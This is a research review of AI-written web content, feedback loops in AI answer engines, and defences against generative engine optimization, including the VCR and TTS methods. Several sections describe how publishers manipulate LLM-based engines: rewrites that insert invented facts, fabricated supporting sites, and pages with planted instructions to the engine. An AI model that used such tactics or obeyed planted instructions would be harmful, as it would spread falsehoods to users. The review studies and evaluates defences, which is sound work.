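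AI writes a larger share of new pages. In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Paredes and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on 55,400 dated English articles. They found that AI had mostly written 49.9% of those published in early 2026, and that the figure had stayed near 50% for five quarters. AI's share of all text online can still rise, because most pages are older. The researchers at Graphite, a marketing agency, suspect that growth stopped because AI articles do badly in search.

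The detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, and missed under 2% of test articles that the researchers had generated with simple prompts. AI articles published online may be harder to catch. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and Pangram missed 31% of them.

### What live engines cite

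Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages whose text they could extract as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot and 7% for ChatGPT. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-written pages here too, the true overall share would be about 23%.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports much higher figures for ChatGPT. In January 2026, 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited were written partly or entirely by AI, and in June the figure was 42.7%. Druck and Smith, who both work for Graphite, mostly asked for comparisons of products, businesses and the like, which attract commercial pages. For their more general questions, the June figure was 27.5%. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing.

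Neither study shows that these citations made answers worse. An AI-written page can be accurate, and a person may have checked it. The detectors also can't identify which model wrote a page, so it is unclear how often an engine reads its own earlier answers.

### Search results that fill up with summaries

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the search company NAVER tested what happens as AI pages become more common in a search index. They collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then had a small language model write 20 new pages per question, each combining some of the original ten, and instructed it to write like an SEO specialist. They added these pages one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages for each question were AI-written.

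At each stage, a ranking method chose ten pages, and a language model answered from them. One method, BM25, scores pages by the words they share with the question, and the other has a language model judge their relevance. In a second version of the experiment, the added pages were harmful. A model wrote them as clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible false ones.

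| Pages added | Ranking method | AI share of top ten when half the pool is AI | AI share of top ten when two-thirds is AI | AI share of citations at the end | Correct answers, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | BM25 | 68% | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Summaries | Language model | 76% | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Harmful pages | BM25 | 24% | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Harmful pages | Language model | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

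The summaries took up more than their share of the top ten, but accuracy hardly changed. The summaries were better sources, which helps explain this result. A stronger model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, so the ranking method's preference for them was partly justified.

Yu and colleagues describe the result as a severe loss of source diversity, but they measured only the share of AI pages, not the variety of sources. Their concern is still reasonable. If the hobbyist's battery test is one of ten original pages and eight summaries repeat its result, an answer can cite nine pages that all depend on one test. If that test were wrong, its result would look just as well supported, which could also mislead schemes that judge pages by whether they agree.

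The harmful pages did much worse. BM25 still put about two of them in each top ten, but the answering model almost never cited them. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to their falsehoods because, unlike the summaries, they had no original pages to draw on. A manipulator who copied a good page and changed one figure might be cited more often. The language model that ranked the pages had also written them, so it may have been unusually good at recognising them.

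### When a model reads its own answers

The NAVER experiment doesn't contain a full loop, because its AI pages came from the original pages, not from the engine's answers. Druck and Smith simulated a full loop, starting each simulation with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model wrote ten answers from those pages, then expanded an answer into an article, which became a source for the next round.

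They tried three designs. In the first, ten new articles replaced all the sources in every round. In the second, one new article replaced one original source per round. In the third, which is the closest to a live engine, new articles joined a growing pool that still contained the originals, and a search tool chose the extracts that the model read.

For questions that ask for a list, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. For other questions, the two answers in every pair they checked had to be paraphrases of each other. Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition before any article was added. The search design collapsed somewhat less often than the others, in roughly three-quarters of cases. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed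 the effect, and answers did not collapse in a control without the new articles.

Replacing a single article was sometimes enough to cause collapse. In the second design, 3% of list questions had collapsed at the start and 23% after one source was replaced. Replacing every source at once raised the figure only slightly further, to 29%.

The outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose ten answers about earbuds all name Sony, and five also name a small brand. If one of the ten is picked at random to become an article, and the model then follows that article completely, the small brand is equally likely to appear in every later answer or in none. On average it gets as many mentions as before, but the answers no longer vary. In one of the simulations, about the best Twitch streamers, a streamer named in half of the first answers was named in every answer by the fifth round, while another frequent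 name disappeared. Repeating the simulation produced different survivors, so survival was not a reliable sign of merit.

This requires the model to rely heavily on the new article, and it did. After one replacement, the model's own article had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for the original AI-written pages and 7.4% for the original human-written ones. A general preference for AI writing therefore doesn't explain why the model favored its own article.

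The model cited its own articles more often than the originals, even after controlling for quality scores. Its articles answered the question more directly, which might have explained the difference, so Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance and organisation. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-written pages had an advantage of 26 percentage points.

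Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own writing, but they can't tell whether the style or the content matters. Content seems a likely explanation because each article was an expanded answer to the same question, drawn from nearly the same sources. It could therefore support almost every sentence of the next answer, while an original page might support only one or two. Scores from 1 to 5 may not fully capture that difference. Adding an article in the model's style that gives a different answer could help separate the two explanations.

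The simulations also leave out conditions that might keep live answers varied. No new outside pages appeared, one model wrote all the added articles, and each article addressed the exact question the model would be asked next. On the web, people publish new tests, use different models and write about other questions. Answers that named many things at the start were less likely to collapse.

### How much AI writing can an archive absorb?

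In Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fresh human writing does continue, and its amount can change. They model an archive such as Wikipedia with five quantities that affect one another: its size, its quality, the skill of an AI model, the skill of the people who use it, and the number of questions they ask the AI. Leaving out a term for gradual decay, the quality $q$ of the archive changes at the rate

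$$\dot q=\frac{h}{K}(q_H-q)+\frac{m}{K}(\sigma q-q)$$

Here $K$ is the size of the archive, $h$ is the rate at which people add material of quality $q_H$, and $m$ is the rate at which the archive admits AI material. The AI's accuracy is $\sigma q$, where $\sigma$ is its skill on a scale from 0 to 1. If $h$, $m$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, quality settles at

$$q=\frac{h\,q_H}{h+m(1-\sigma)}$$

With $q_H=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.8$, quality is 0.79 when there is as much AI material as human material, and 0.32 when there is ten times as much.

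In the part of the model described so far, quality declines smoothly as $m$ grows. The other parts create tipping points. An AI trained on a worse archive loses skill, which lowers $\sigma$. People who learn from worse material also become less skilled, so they contribute less and ask the AI more questions, which lowers $h$ and raises $m$. Each change reduces quality further. Moderation counteracts this decline, because the archive admits less AI material when its accuracy falls below a threshold.

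Nettasinghe and Zhao compared nine simulated scenarios. The archive grew healthily when the coefficient for human contributions was ten times the one for AI and people learned more from the archive than from AI. When they reversed both conditions, the archive's quality and the skills of people and AI all declined. In a scenario where AI's coefficient was only slightly higher than the human one, raising the moderation threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevented collapse. It is unclear whether moderation alone would have prevented collapse in the worst case. The scenarios also don't show exactly when growth turns into collapse.

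The assumption that $\sigma$ is below 1 makes decline likely, because it means AI material is always worse than the archive's average. This isn't true of all AI writing, since the summaries in the NAVER experiment were correct more often than the pages they drew on. The assumption may be more accurate over the long run, because an AI model can summarise old earbud tests but can't run a new one.

Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted part of the model to Wikipedia data. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96, while the human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22. But they used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for questions put to AI and did not identify AI-written articles, so the change may reflect anything that altered how new articles relate to page views and active editors.

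### Have live engines been damaged?

Researchers have shown that live engines cite AI-written pages, but not that this has made the engines' answers less varied or less accurate. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that collapse is already happening outside their simulations.

Some evidence suggests that the web itself has become less diverse. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites over 33 months. AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and overall similarity was higher in months with more AI text. The study found no significant rise in factual errors, but with so few months to compare, it could have missed a moderate effect.

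Model collapse happens in training, when a model learns from its own output. Common patterns become more frequent in its training data and rare ones less frequent, and after several generations the model can lose the rare ones entirely. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained this way drifted from the truth when they had too little fresh real data.

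The collapse that Druck and Smith simulated leaves the model unchanged. If someone removed the articles it wrote, its answers should become varied again, whereas a model that has lost knowledge in training would need retraining. The two kinds of collapse could eventually combine if companies train new models on pages that repeat the collapsed answers.

None of these studies shows model collapse in a commercial system. Dolezal and colleagues consider it a real concern for the first stage of training, which uses text from the web, but expect little effect on later stages, which mostly use newly made data. They also point out that the web contains output from many models, and it is still unclear whether collapse occurs when models learn from one another's writing as well as their own.

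## Can an engine reward checkable facts and penalise manipulation?

To reward improvement but not manipulation, an engine has to identify which changes make a page more useful. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing any rule that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. For example, an engine may detect that good earbud reviews usually contain a table of battery lives. Before rewarding tables, it would need evidence that adding one makes a review better, and not just that careful reviewers tend to include them.

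Xu, Guo and Xiong propose a method that needs less knowledge than this. Their engine lowers the rank of pages that show signs of manipulation but gives publishers credit for making facts that were already on the page easier to find. They support the method with proofs about a simplified model and with simulations in which language models play the publisher and the engine.

### Five rounds of rewriting

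Xu and colleagues model the contest between publisher and engine as a repeated game. In each round, the publisher rewrites its pages in response to the engine's current defence. The engine sees the pages before and after the rewrite, but not the publisher's strategy. It uses these pairs to guess what the publisher is exploiting and adjusts its defence for the next round.

In the simulation, each question comes with five candidate pages. The publisher rewrites pages with AutoGEO, Wu and colleagues' method for inferring an engine's preferences from the pages its answers use. On the engine's side, a language model lists the differences between the old and new versions, turns them into rules for spotting suspicious pages, and then discards general advice such as "be relevant", because honest pages follow that too. The main game runs for five rounds, on up to 1,000 test questions from each of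 three collections, which cover shopping, general and research questions.

When the engine only warned its answering model about suspicious pages, the publisher's tactics changed over the rounds. At first, the publisher mostly added headings and bullet points and made the wording more concise. By the third round, it was moving claims to the front and trying to make its pages look like authentic sources. Xu and colleagues follow one shopping page about video games, which by the fifth round advertised "over 100 unique dinosaurs", which the original didn't support. They counted four to six unsupported claims under the warning defence and one under their own method.

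This is only one page, but this kind of drift makes sense because the simulated publisher never gets new evidence. Once better formatting stops helping, it can change little besides the wording and the facts.

### When a penalty hits good pages

Penalties can fail even when an engine recognises the signs of manipulation, because good pages may show the same signs. In the model, page $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and a level $m_i$ of visible signs of manipulation, such as dense statistics or very confident phrasing. The engine divides citations by a softmax rule using the score

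$$v_i=\beta q_i-\alpha m_i+b_i$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $b_i$ covers everything else. A small increase in $\alpha$ changes the page's citation share $c_i$ at the rate $-c_i(m_i-\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the average level of $m$, weighted by citations. The penalty therefore takes citations only from pages that look more manipulative than this average.

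Let $B$ be the visibility that the publisher's rewritten pages lose per unit of penalty, when the penalty is small. The engine wants this loss, but it also wants to avoid suppressing good pages. If $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and signs of manipulation across pages, the engine chooses $\alpha$ to minimise

$$L(\alpha)=g(0)-B\alpha+\mu\beta\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_m\,\alpha+\tfrac12(Q+\gamma)\alpha^2$$

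Here $g(0)$ is the rewritten pages' visibility without a penalty, $\mu$ is how much the engine cares about suppressing good pages, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $m$. The last term combines the curvature $Q$ of the visibility loss with an extra cost $\gamma$ for strong penalties. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\alpha^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{B-\mu\beta\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_m}{Q+\gamma}\right)$$

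The best penalty is zero once the correlation $\rho$ reaches $B/(\mu\beta\sigma_q\sigma_m)$. For example, if $B$ is 0.1, $\mu\beta\sigma_q\sigma_m$ is 0.2 and $Q+\gamma$ is 0.5, the best penalty is 0.2 with no correlation, 0.1 at a correlation of 0.25, and zero at 0.5 or more.

A publisher can push the engine towards that point by copying features of good pages, which raises $\rho$, or by making its pages look less unusual, which lowers $B$. If $B$ fell to 0.05 in the example, a correlation of only 0.25 would be enough to make the best penalty zero.

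Another option for the publisher is to change tricks faster than the engine can learn them. Xu and colleagues show that, for small penalties, the visibility a defence removes is roughly proportional to

$$(1-e)\,s\,\alpha$$

where $s$ is the average level of manipulation on the publisher's pages and $e$ is the error in the engine's guess about the publisher's rewriting rule. The error is 0 if the guess is exact and 1 if the guess has nothing to do with the real rule. If $\alpha$ or $s$ falls towards zero, or $e$ rises towards 1, the defence removes almost nothing. Xu and colleagues call this an inert outcome.

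### Credit for facts the page already had

Their alternative is called VCR, for verifiable-content reward. A language model compares the original page with the rewrite and counts two things. The first is $n$, the number of facts that the original supports and the rewrite makes easier to extract, such as a price that was buried in a paragraph. The second is the number of specific claims that the original doesn't support. The engine then adjusts the page's suspicion score:

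$$s_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{base}}-\lambda\min(c_{\max},\,c_n n)$$

The base score comes from the rules learned from past rewrites. Each creditable fact is worth $c_n$, the total credit can't exceed the cap $c_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the reward. The engine ranks less suspicious pages higher in the list it gives the answering model and warns the model about the others, without removing any.

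Suppose the hobbyist moves two facts to the top of the page, the battery life and the price of the cheapest pair. The new layout looks a little like GEO, so the page's base suspicion is 0.30. If each fact gets a credit of 0.04, up to a cap of 0.10, the score falls to 0.22. A rival page with the same layout but an invented laboratory figure gets no credit for the figure and stays at 0.30 or higher, so the hobbyist's page comes first. Because of the cap, moving ten facts to the top would lower the score only to 0.20.

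The method adds a term, $\lambda n$, to the page's score in the model, so publishers can gain from something other than quality and tricks. Xu and colleagues prove that for a small enough $\lambda$, the supported content publishers add and the benefit to readers are both proportional to $\lambda$, while the publisher's own payoff changes only in proportion to $\lambda^2$.

The proof assumes that readers benefit from supported content and that such content is uncorrelated with signs of manipulation. Xu and colleagues measured correlations between −0.05 and 0.10, so the second assumption looks reasonable. But the proof applies only to small values of $\lambda$, and the experiments set $\lambda$ to 1, which may be too large.

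### VCR against three simpler defences

Xu and colleagues compared VCR with three other defences: a warning to the answering model, rejection of any page whose suspicion score exceeded 0.45, and a filter that removed 24 typical GEO phrases. They report two percentages for each defence. The defence score is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes. The exposure score is the difference between the rewritten pages' visibility after the defence and the original pages' visibility. Their headline figure, Net, is the sum of the two scores.

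The table below shows the results after five rounds on shopping questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers. The quality columns show average grades, from 0 to 1, assigned by language models.

| Defence | Defence score | Exposure score | Net | Quality of rewritten pages | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.724 | 0.506 |
| Hard rejection | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 | 0.741 | 0.515 |
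| Phrase filter | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 0.760 | 0.520 |

VCR also had the highest Net in the other eight combinations of question set and answering model, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its Net ranged from 3.3 to 25.6 and averaged 12.1 points above the best alternative. Earlier repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the smallest of these advantages could be due to chance.

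Hard rejection could greatly reduce a page's visibility, but its effect was inconsistent. On shopping questions, it left the rewritten pages with about half the visibility of the originals, although the rewriting had given them no advantage. With Claude on research questions, the loss was 85.7%. With GPT-4o mini on research questions, however, the rewritten pages ended up 20.0% more visible than the originals, perhaps because the engine had rejected more of the competing pages. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that a strict filter may penalise small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while a permissive one favours whoever can produce the most content. It recommends judging defences by false positives, source diversity and effects on competition, as well as by how much manipulation they stop.

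VCR needs both the penalty and the reward. When Xu and colleagues removed the reward, the defence became the ordinary warning and had almost no effect. When they removed the penalty and kept the reward, Net turned negative. Giving the answering model the same information in its prompt, without reordering the pages, did no better than removing the reward.

They also told the publisher exactly how VCR works and let it optimise against the rule. VCR's Net fell but stayed far above the warning's. This result is encouraging because an engine's rule is unlikely to stay secret.

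### What the headline score measures

Net is a poor measure of how well a defence works. Let $g_0$ be the visibility of the original pages, $g_a$ the visibility of the rewritten pages without a defence, and $g_d$ their visibility with one. The two scores are

$$\text{defence}=\frac{g_a-g_d}{g_a},\qquad \text{exposure}=\frac{g_d-g_0}{g_0}$$

Xu and colleagues don't simplify the sum, but the ones cancel and leave

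$$\text{Net}=\frac{g_d}{g_0}-\frac{g_d}{g_a}=\frac{g_d\,(g_a-g_0)}{g_0\,g_a}$$

Net is therefore positive only if $g_a$ is greater than $g_0$, meaning that rewriting would have benefited pages without a defence. For given values of $g_0$ and $g_a$, Net rises with $g_d$, so a defence scores higher when it lets rewritten pages keep more of their visibility.

Suppose rewriting raises a page's visibility from 100 to 120. With no defence, the Net is 20. A defence that returns visibility to 100 has a Net of 16.7, and one that cuts it to 60 has a Net of 10.

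The published scores also determine how much the rewriting would have gained without a defence, because $g_a/g_0$ equals $(1+\text{exposure})/(1-\text{defence})$. On shopping questions without a defence, the rewrites produced under VCR would have gained about 19.4%, compared with only 0.7% for those produced under the warning. Those produced under hard rejection or the phrase filter would have lost about 1%. VCR's higher Net therefore comes mainly from its publisher's more effective rewrites. Switching VCR off for the final answers would have raised Net from 16.6 to 19.4.

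The negative result without the penalty also needs a different explanation from the one Xu and colleagues give, which is that the publisher was "farming" the reward. A negative Net means the rewrites would have lost visibility in an undefended engine, and it doesn't show how much the publisher gained from the reward.

The separate scores are more informative. Under VCR, rewriting that would have raised visibility by 19.4% raised it by only 2.2%, so the defence removed most of the advantage without making the page less visible than before. Across the nine combinations, exposure stayed within 5 points of zero but was slightly negative in eight, so these results don't show that publishers gain by rewriting under VCR. The simulated publisher always rewrites, whereas a real one that had to pay for the work might not.

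More effective rewrites could be a good sign if they work because they contain more useful facts. Net can't show this, so the claim that VCR improves content rests on the direct quality grades. On shopping questions, the rewritten pages scored 0.760, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences, an improvement of 3% to 5%. Factual accuracy improved a little more, to 0.820 from a previous best of 0.788. One would expect this pattern if the reward discouraged invented facts.

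For answers, the improvement was 1% to 3%, and only 0.005 points over the best alternatives. GPT-4o mini both graded the answers and counted the facts that earned credit, so the grades may partly reflect that model's biases. Three judges from different companies agreed that VCR's rewrites contained more creditable facts, but they were measuring what VCR rewards rather than how useful the answers were. The comparison is only between defences, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten pages were better than the originals. The quality grades are modest evidence that VCR leads to better pages, and weaker evidence that readers get better answers.

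### Judging a rewrite from its text

Other defences try to recognise bad rewrites directly. They perform well in tests, but they don't all draw the line in the same place.

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model on pairs of pages to rank each original above its GEO rewrite. They also gave the answering model written advice drawn from earlier successes and failures. Across five language models, the share of answers that used a rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. Answer quality hardly changed, and the answers still made good use of the untouched pages.

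However, the rewrites kept the original facts, and the ranking model learned to demote them even though some may have been clearer than the originals. This defence could therefore penalise the hobbyist for improving the page by putting the test result at the top. Li and colleagues acknowledge that statistics, citations and an authoritative style also characterise good honest pages, the same correlation that makes penalties harmful in the game. They found a similar problem with a fixed warning. With GPT-5.5, the warning reduced the use of rewritten pages from 45% to 36% of answers, but it also cut the use of honest evidence from 90% to 72% of its normal level.

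In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) instead separated acceptable rewriting from manipulation by whether it introduced falsehoods. For each of 247 questions, a language model rewrote one page twice, once keeping every fact and once adding a false claim backed by invented authorities or studies. Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7% of the time, counting a hedged or contradicted repetition as half a success. Two general safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, lowered this by only 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the pages contained nothing toxic or otherwise against the filters' rules.

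A small detector trained on such pairs lowered the success rate to 29.2%. It blocked 10.3% of passages from pages with a false claim, 2.2% from faithful rewrites and 2.3% from untouched pages. A detector can therefore distinguish some dishonest rewrites from honest ones, but it may be recognising the style of the invented evidence rather than the falsehood. When the researchers produced the false pages with a separately written set of instructions, the detector reduced successful attacks by 32%, down from 47%. They also didn't test a publisher who knew about the detector, so the result corresponds to the first round of the repeated game.

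False positives can make answers worse as well as hurt publishers. With one answering model, Granite Guardian worsened the outcome for 74 questions and improved it for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim, which left the claim unopposed.

Numbers are easier to check because there may be a specification to compare them with. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published pages for 80 fictional brands and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank them. Each brand had one original product page and five rewritten versions, all with the same specifications and nearly the same price. An automatic checker flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that the specifications didn't support, including all 80 from a method that adds statistics. In a sample of 50 descriptions,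 the checker agreed with the majority of human reviewers on all 50.

Kong and colleagues then moved the flagged pages to the bottom of the recorded rankings. The method that adds statistics lost all its first places, but the strongest method, CORE, gained slightly, with its share of first places on ChatGPT rising from 82.5% to 86.3%. CORE repeatedly revises its text in response to observed rankings. Only one of its 80 descriptions had a flagged number, so its advantage came almost entirely from other features of the text.

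Because the products were equally good, much of CORE's gain counts as manipulation under the definition used here, and checking numbers can't remove it. The choice of language model may matter more. When Kong and colleagues gave the same text directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ranked CORE's version last on average and put the original first for 45% of brands.

### What the engine checks against

VCR checks a rewrite against the engine's stored copy of the earlier page, which the publisher can't change. But it tests only whether the two versions agree, so a false statement in the original can still earn credit, as Xu and colleagues point out. A publisher could put an invented battery life far down the page, wait for the engine to read it, and then earn credit for moving it to the top.

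Conversely, the engine counts genuine new evidence as unsupported. If the hobbyist tests a seventh pair of earbuds and adds the result, nothing in the earlier version of the page supports it. This never happens in the simulation, because its publishers have nothing new to report. VCR therefore rewards better presentation of old facts but gives no extra reward for the month of testing that produced them.

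It also gives no bonus to a page that never changes. A hobbyist who put the result at the top from the beginning could rank below one who first put it lower down and later moved it up. The bonus is capped, but it still favours publishers who keep editing over those who never think about answer engines.

New pages earn no credit either, because they have no earlier version for comparison, so the engine can judge them only by their suspicion score. Xu and colleagues argue that VCR still has a large role, citing an earlier study in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. Those proportions may not hold for manipulation, since the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped relied on new articles. Tang and colleagues conclude that defences based on content alone are not enough against coordinated campaigns, and engines also need evidence about the accounts and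 platforms behind the articles.

An engine could instead check claims against other websites, but publishers can create those too. Xu and colleagues tested this by having the publisher write a second page that supported its invented claims. When the engine checked the claims against that page, it missed a substantial share of the inventions. The publisher also lost nearly all of its legitimate credit, so the change weakened both parts of the method.

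Chu and colleagues describe the same tactic of publishing a false claim on one site and citing it from another. They also examined 6,663 citations on pages that their detector had classified as GEO, and rated 69% of them as hard to verify because the cited source had little editorial accountability or was difficult for readers to inspect. Those sources weren't necessarily false, but an engine that treated every working link as support would be easy to mislead. Outside checks need sources that the publisher doesn't control, and so does scoring publishers against their peers, which is discussed later.

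An engine can also judge publishers by what they have supplied in the past. Guo and colleagues designed a rule like this for a simulated market in which an AI agent chooses websites by their profiles. If the agent has cited a site's documents for a similar request, the platform adds that record to the site's profile. If a site has revised its profile and the agent has chosen it at least twice for similar requests without citing it, the platform withdraws the site's opportunity for the current request.

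Over 60 days of requests, this rule cut the share of profile claims with no supporting record by 43.8%. With the rule, the agent also chose better sites than it had when no site revised its profile, and sites that revised their profiles kept most of the exposure they had gained. Applying the rule doesn't require judging whether a sentence looks manipulative, because an empty claim eventually produces a record of failure.

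The rule works less well against a page with an invented battery life, because it counts a citation as a success. If the answering model cites the page for the false figure, the site gets a better record and more chances to be chosen. New sites, honest or not, start with no record.

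## Can an engine make truthful reporting pay?

The defences described so far rely on a page's wording, its earlier versions or its publisher's record. An engine can also compare pages with one another, without knowing the right answer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), which scores each source against the others and drops the low scorers before the engine writes its answer. The evidence for TTS is a set of proofs about a simplified model and tests on pages mostly generated for those tests.

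### Scoring reports without an answer key

TTS adapts peer prediction, a set of methods for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check directly. Suppose a company pays people to say whether restaurants are noisy. If it pays two people whenever their reports match, both can earn the full amount by always saying "noisy" without visiting any restaurants.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a remedy that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. Two visitors gain a point if they agree about the same restaurant, and lose a point if one visitor's report on a second restaurant matches the other's report on a third. If both always say "noisy", they match both times and score zero. Suppose instead that both visit and report what they find. They both find a restaurant noisy 40% of the time and both find it quiet 30% of the time. They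 disagree the remaining 30%, with each equally likely to be the one who finds it noisy. Their reports then match 70% of the time on the same restaurant and 50.5% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.195 points.

The field has two standards for such a rule. Under a strongly truthful rule, honest reporting earns more than any other strategy. Under an informed-truthful rule, no strategy earns more than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the evidence earns less.

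### From web pages to scores

TTS replaces the visitors with web pages and the restaurants with factual claims. To score a page, a language model drafts an answer from the other retrieved pages and splits the draft into single claims, such as "the cheapest pair runs for 5 hours 40 minutes". For each claim, it then records whether each page supports it, contradicts it or takes no position. A different figure for the same quantity counts as a contradiction. The engine scores the pages, drops those below a cut-off and writes the final answer from the rest.

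Leaving a page out of the draft stops its owner from choosing the claims it is tested on. If the page were included, a seller could fill it with claims on which the other pages' positions were easy to predict, and the engine would grade the page on those claims. To save work, the engine can split the pages randomly into two groups and test each group on claims from the other group's draft.

For page $i$ and another page $j$, the expected score is

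$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,\eta_i\,\eta_j$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true, and $\alpha$ is the share of claims on which a page takes a position. The informativeness $\eta$ is the page's chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. A page that is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones has an $\eta$ of 0.8. A page's overall score is its average score over all the other pages.

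Suppose half the claims are true, every page takes a position on all of them, and the other pages have an informativeness of 0.8.

| What the author does | Informativeness | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on unrelated claims | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what they found | 0.8 | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Flips a quarter of the claims | 0.4 | 66% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Supports every claim | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

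The score depends on coverage as well as honesty. A page that covers only 30% of the claims but is right 90% of the time would get 0.096, less than the 0.12 for a page that covers all of them but is right only 65% of the time. A hobbyist who timed six pairs of earbuds and wrote only about the results is therefore at a disadvantage when the question is which earbuds to buy.

Scores also shrink when nearly all the claims are true. With $\pi$ at 0.9, the honest page in the table would get 0.115. If every page supported every claim, pages would agree as often on unrelated claims as on the same claim, so all of them would score zero however accurate they were. A fixed cut-off above zero would then reject every page, so an engine needs another rule for questions on which all the pages agree.

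### The theorems and their conditions

In the model, an author's payoff rises by a fixed amount if the engine includes the page and falls if the author investigates the facts. Jiang, Feng and Mehta prove three main results about such authors.

The first is that TTS becomes informed-truthful as the number of claims grows, if the cut-off is above zero and below an honest page's expected score. This still allows a lot of lying. At the tests' cut-off of 0.06, the honest author in the table could flip 40% of the claims and still expect to be included.

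The second result closes much of this gap by placing the cut-off halfway between the honest score and the best score available to an author who misreports at least a given share of claims. With enough claims, an honest author then gains strictly more than one who misreports that much. In the example, the paper's formula requires about 2,100 claims to ensure that flipping a quarter of them gains an author no more than a tenth of the value of being included. No ordinary answer contains thousands of claims, though fewer may be enough in practice because the formula gives a worst-case bound.

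In the third result, the chance of inclusion rises in a straight line with the score instead of depending on a cut-off. Honesty is then the best strategy with as few as three claims, if investigating costs little enough. But scores can range from −1 to 1, so the steepest line that always gives a valid probability is $0.5+0.5\times\text{score}$. The engine would include the honest page 66% of the time and the page that supports everything 50% of the time, so investigating would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 16% of the value of being included.

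All three results assume that the claims are independent and equally likely to be true, and that errors on different pages are independent. They also assume that the other pages are informative on average and that the language model reads each page's positions correctly. The proofs treat silence as a fixed feature of a page, so they don't cover an author who deliberately leaves out a bad battery result.

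The most serious limitation may be the assumption that a page's author cares only about being included in the answer. Shnayder and colleagues point out that peer prediction assumes people gain from their reports only through the payment, which excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. Many publishers are in that position. If a seller lies about battery life and tells the truth about 19 other claims, its expected score falls only from 0.32 to 0.288. The seller stays in the answer, and the battery claim, its most profitable one, may appear there too.

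### Seven pages per question

Jiang, Feng and Mehta tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers facts such as names, dates and drug information. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote seven pages. Four faithfully paraphrased the reference answer, one was correct but very short, one gave a false answer with invented details, and one combined a false answer with planted instructions to the engine. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran the scoring and wrote the answers.

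| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all seven pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to use majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary of claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

TTS cost about $0.07 a question at commercial prices. An engine could spend less by running TTS on only a sample of questions and using the results to build reputations for sources.

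These gains are large, but the ordinary summaries did surprisingly badly given that five of the engine's seven pages were correct. The planted instructions are a likely reason. No test used a filter that removed only those instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparing facts. The ordinary summaries still did badly when the pipeline used the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, though newer models may resist such instructions better.

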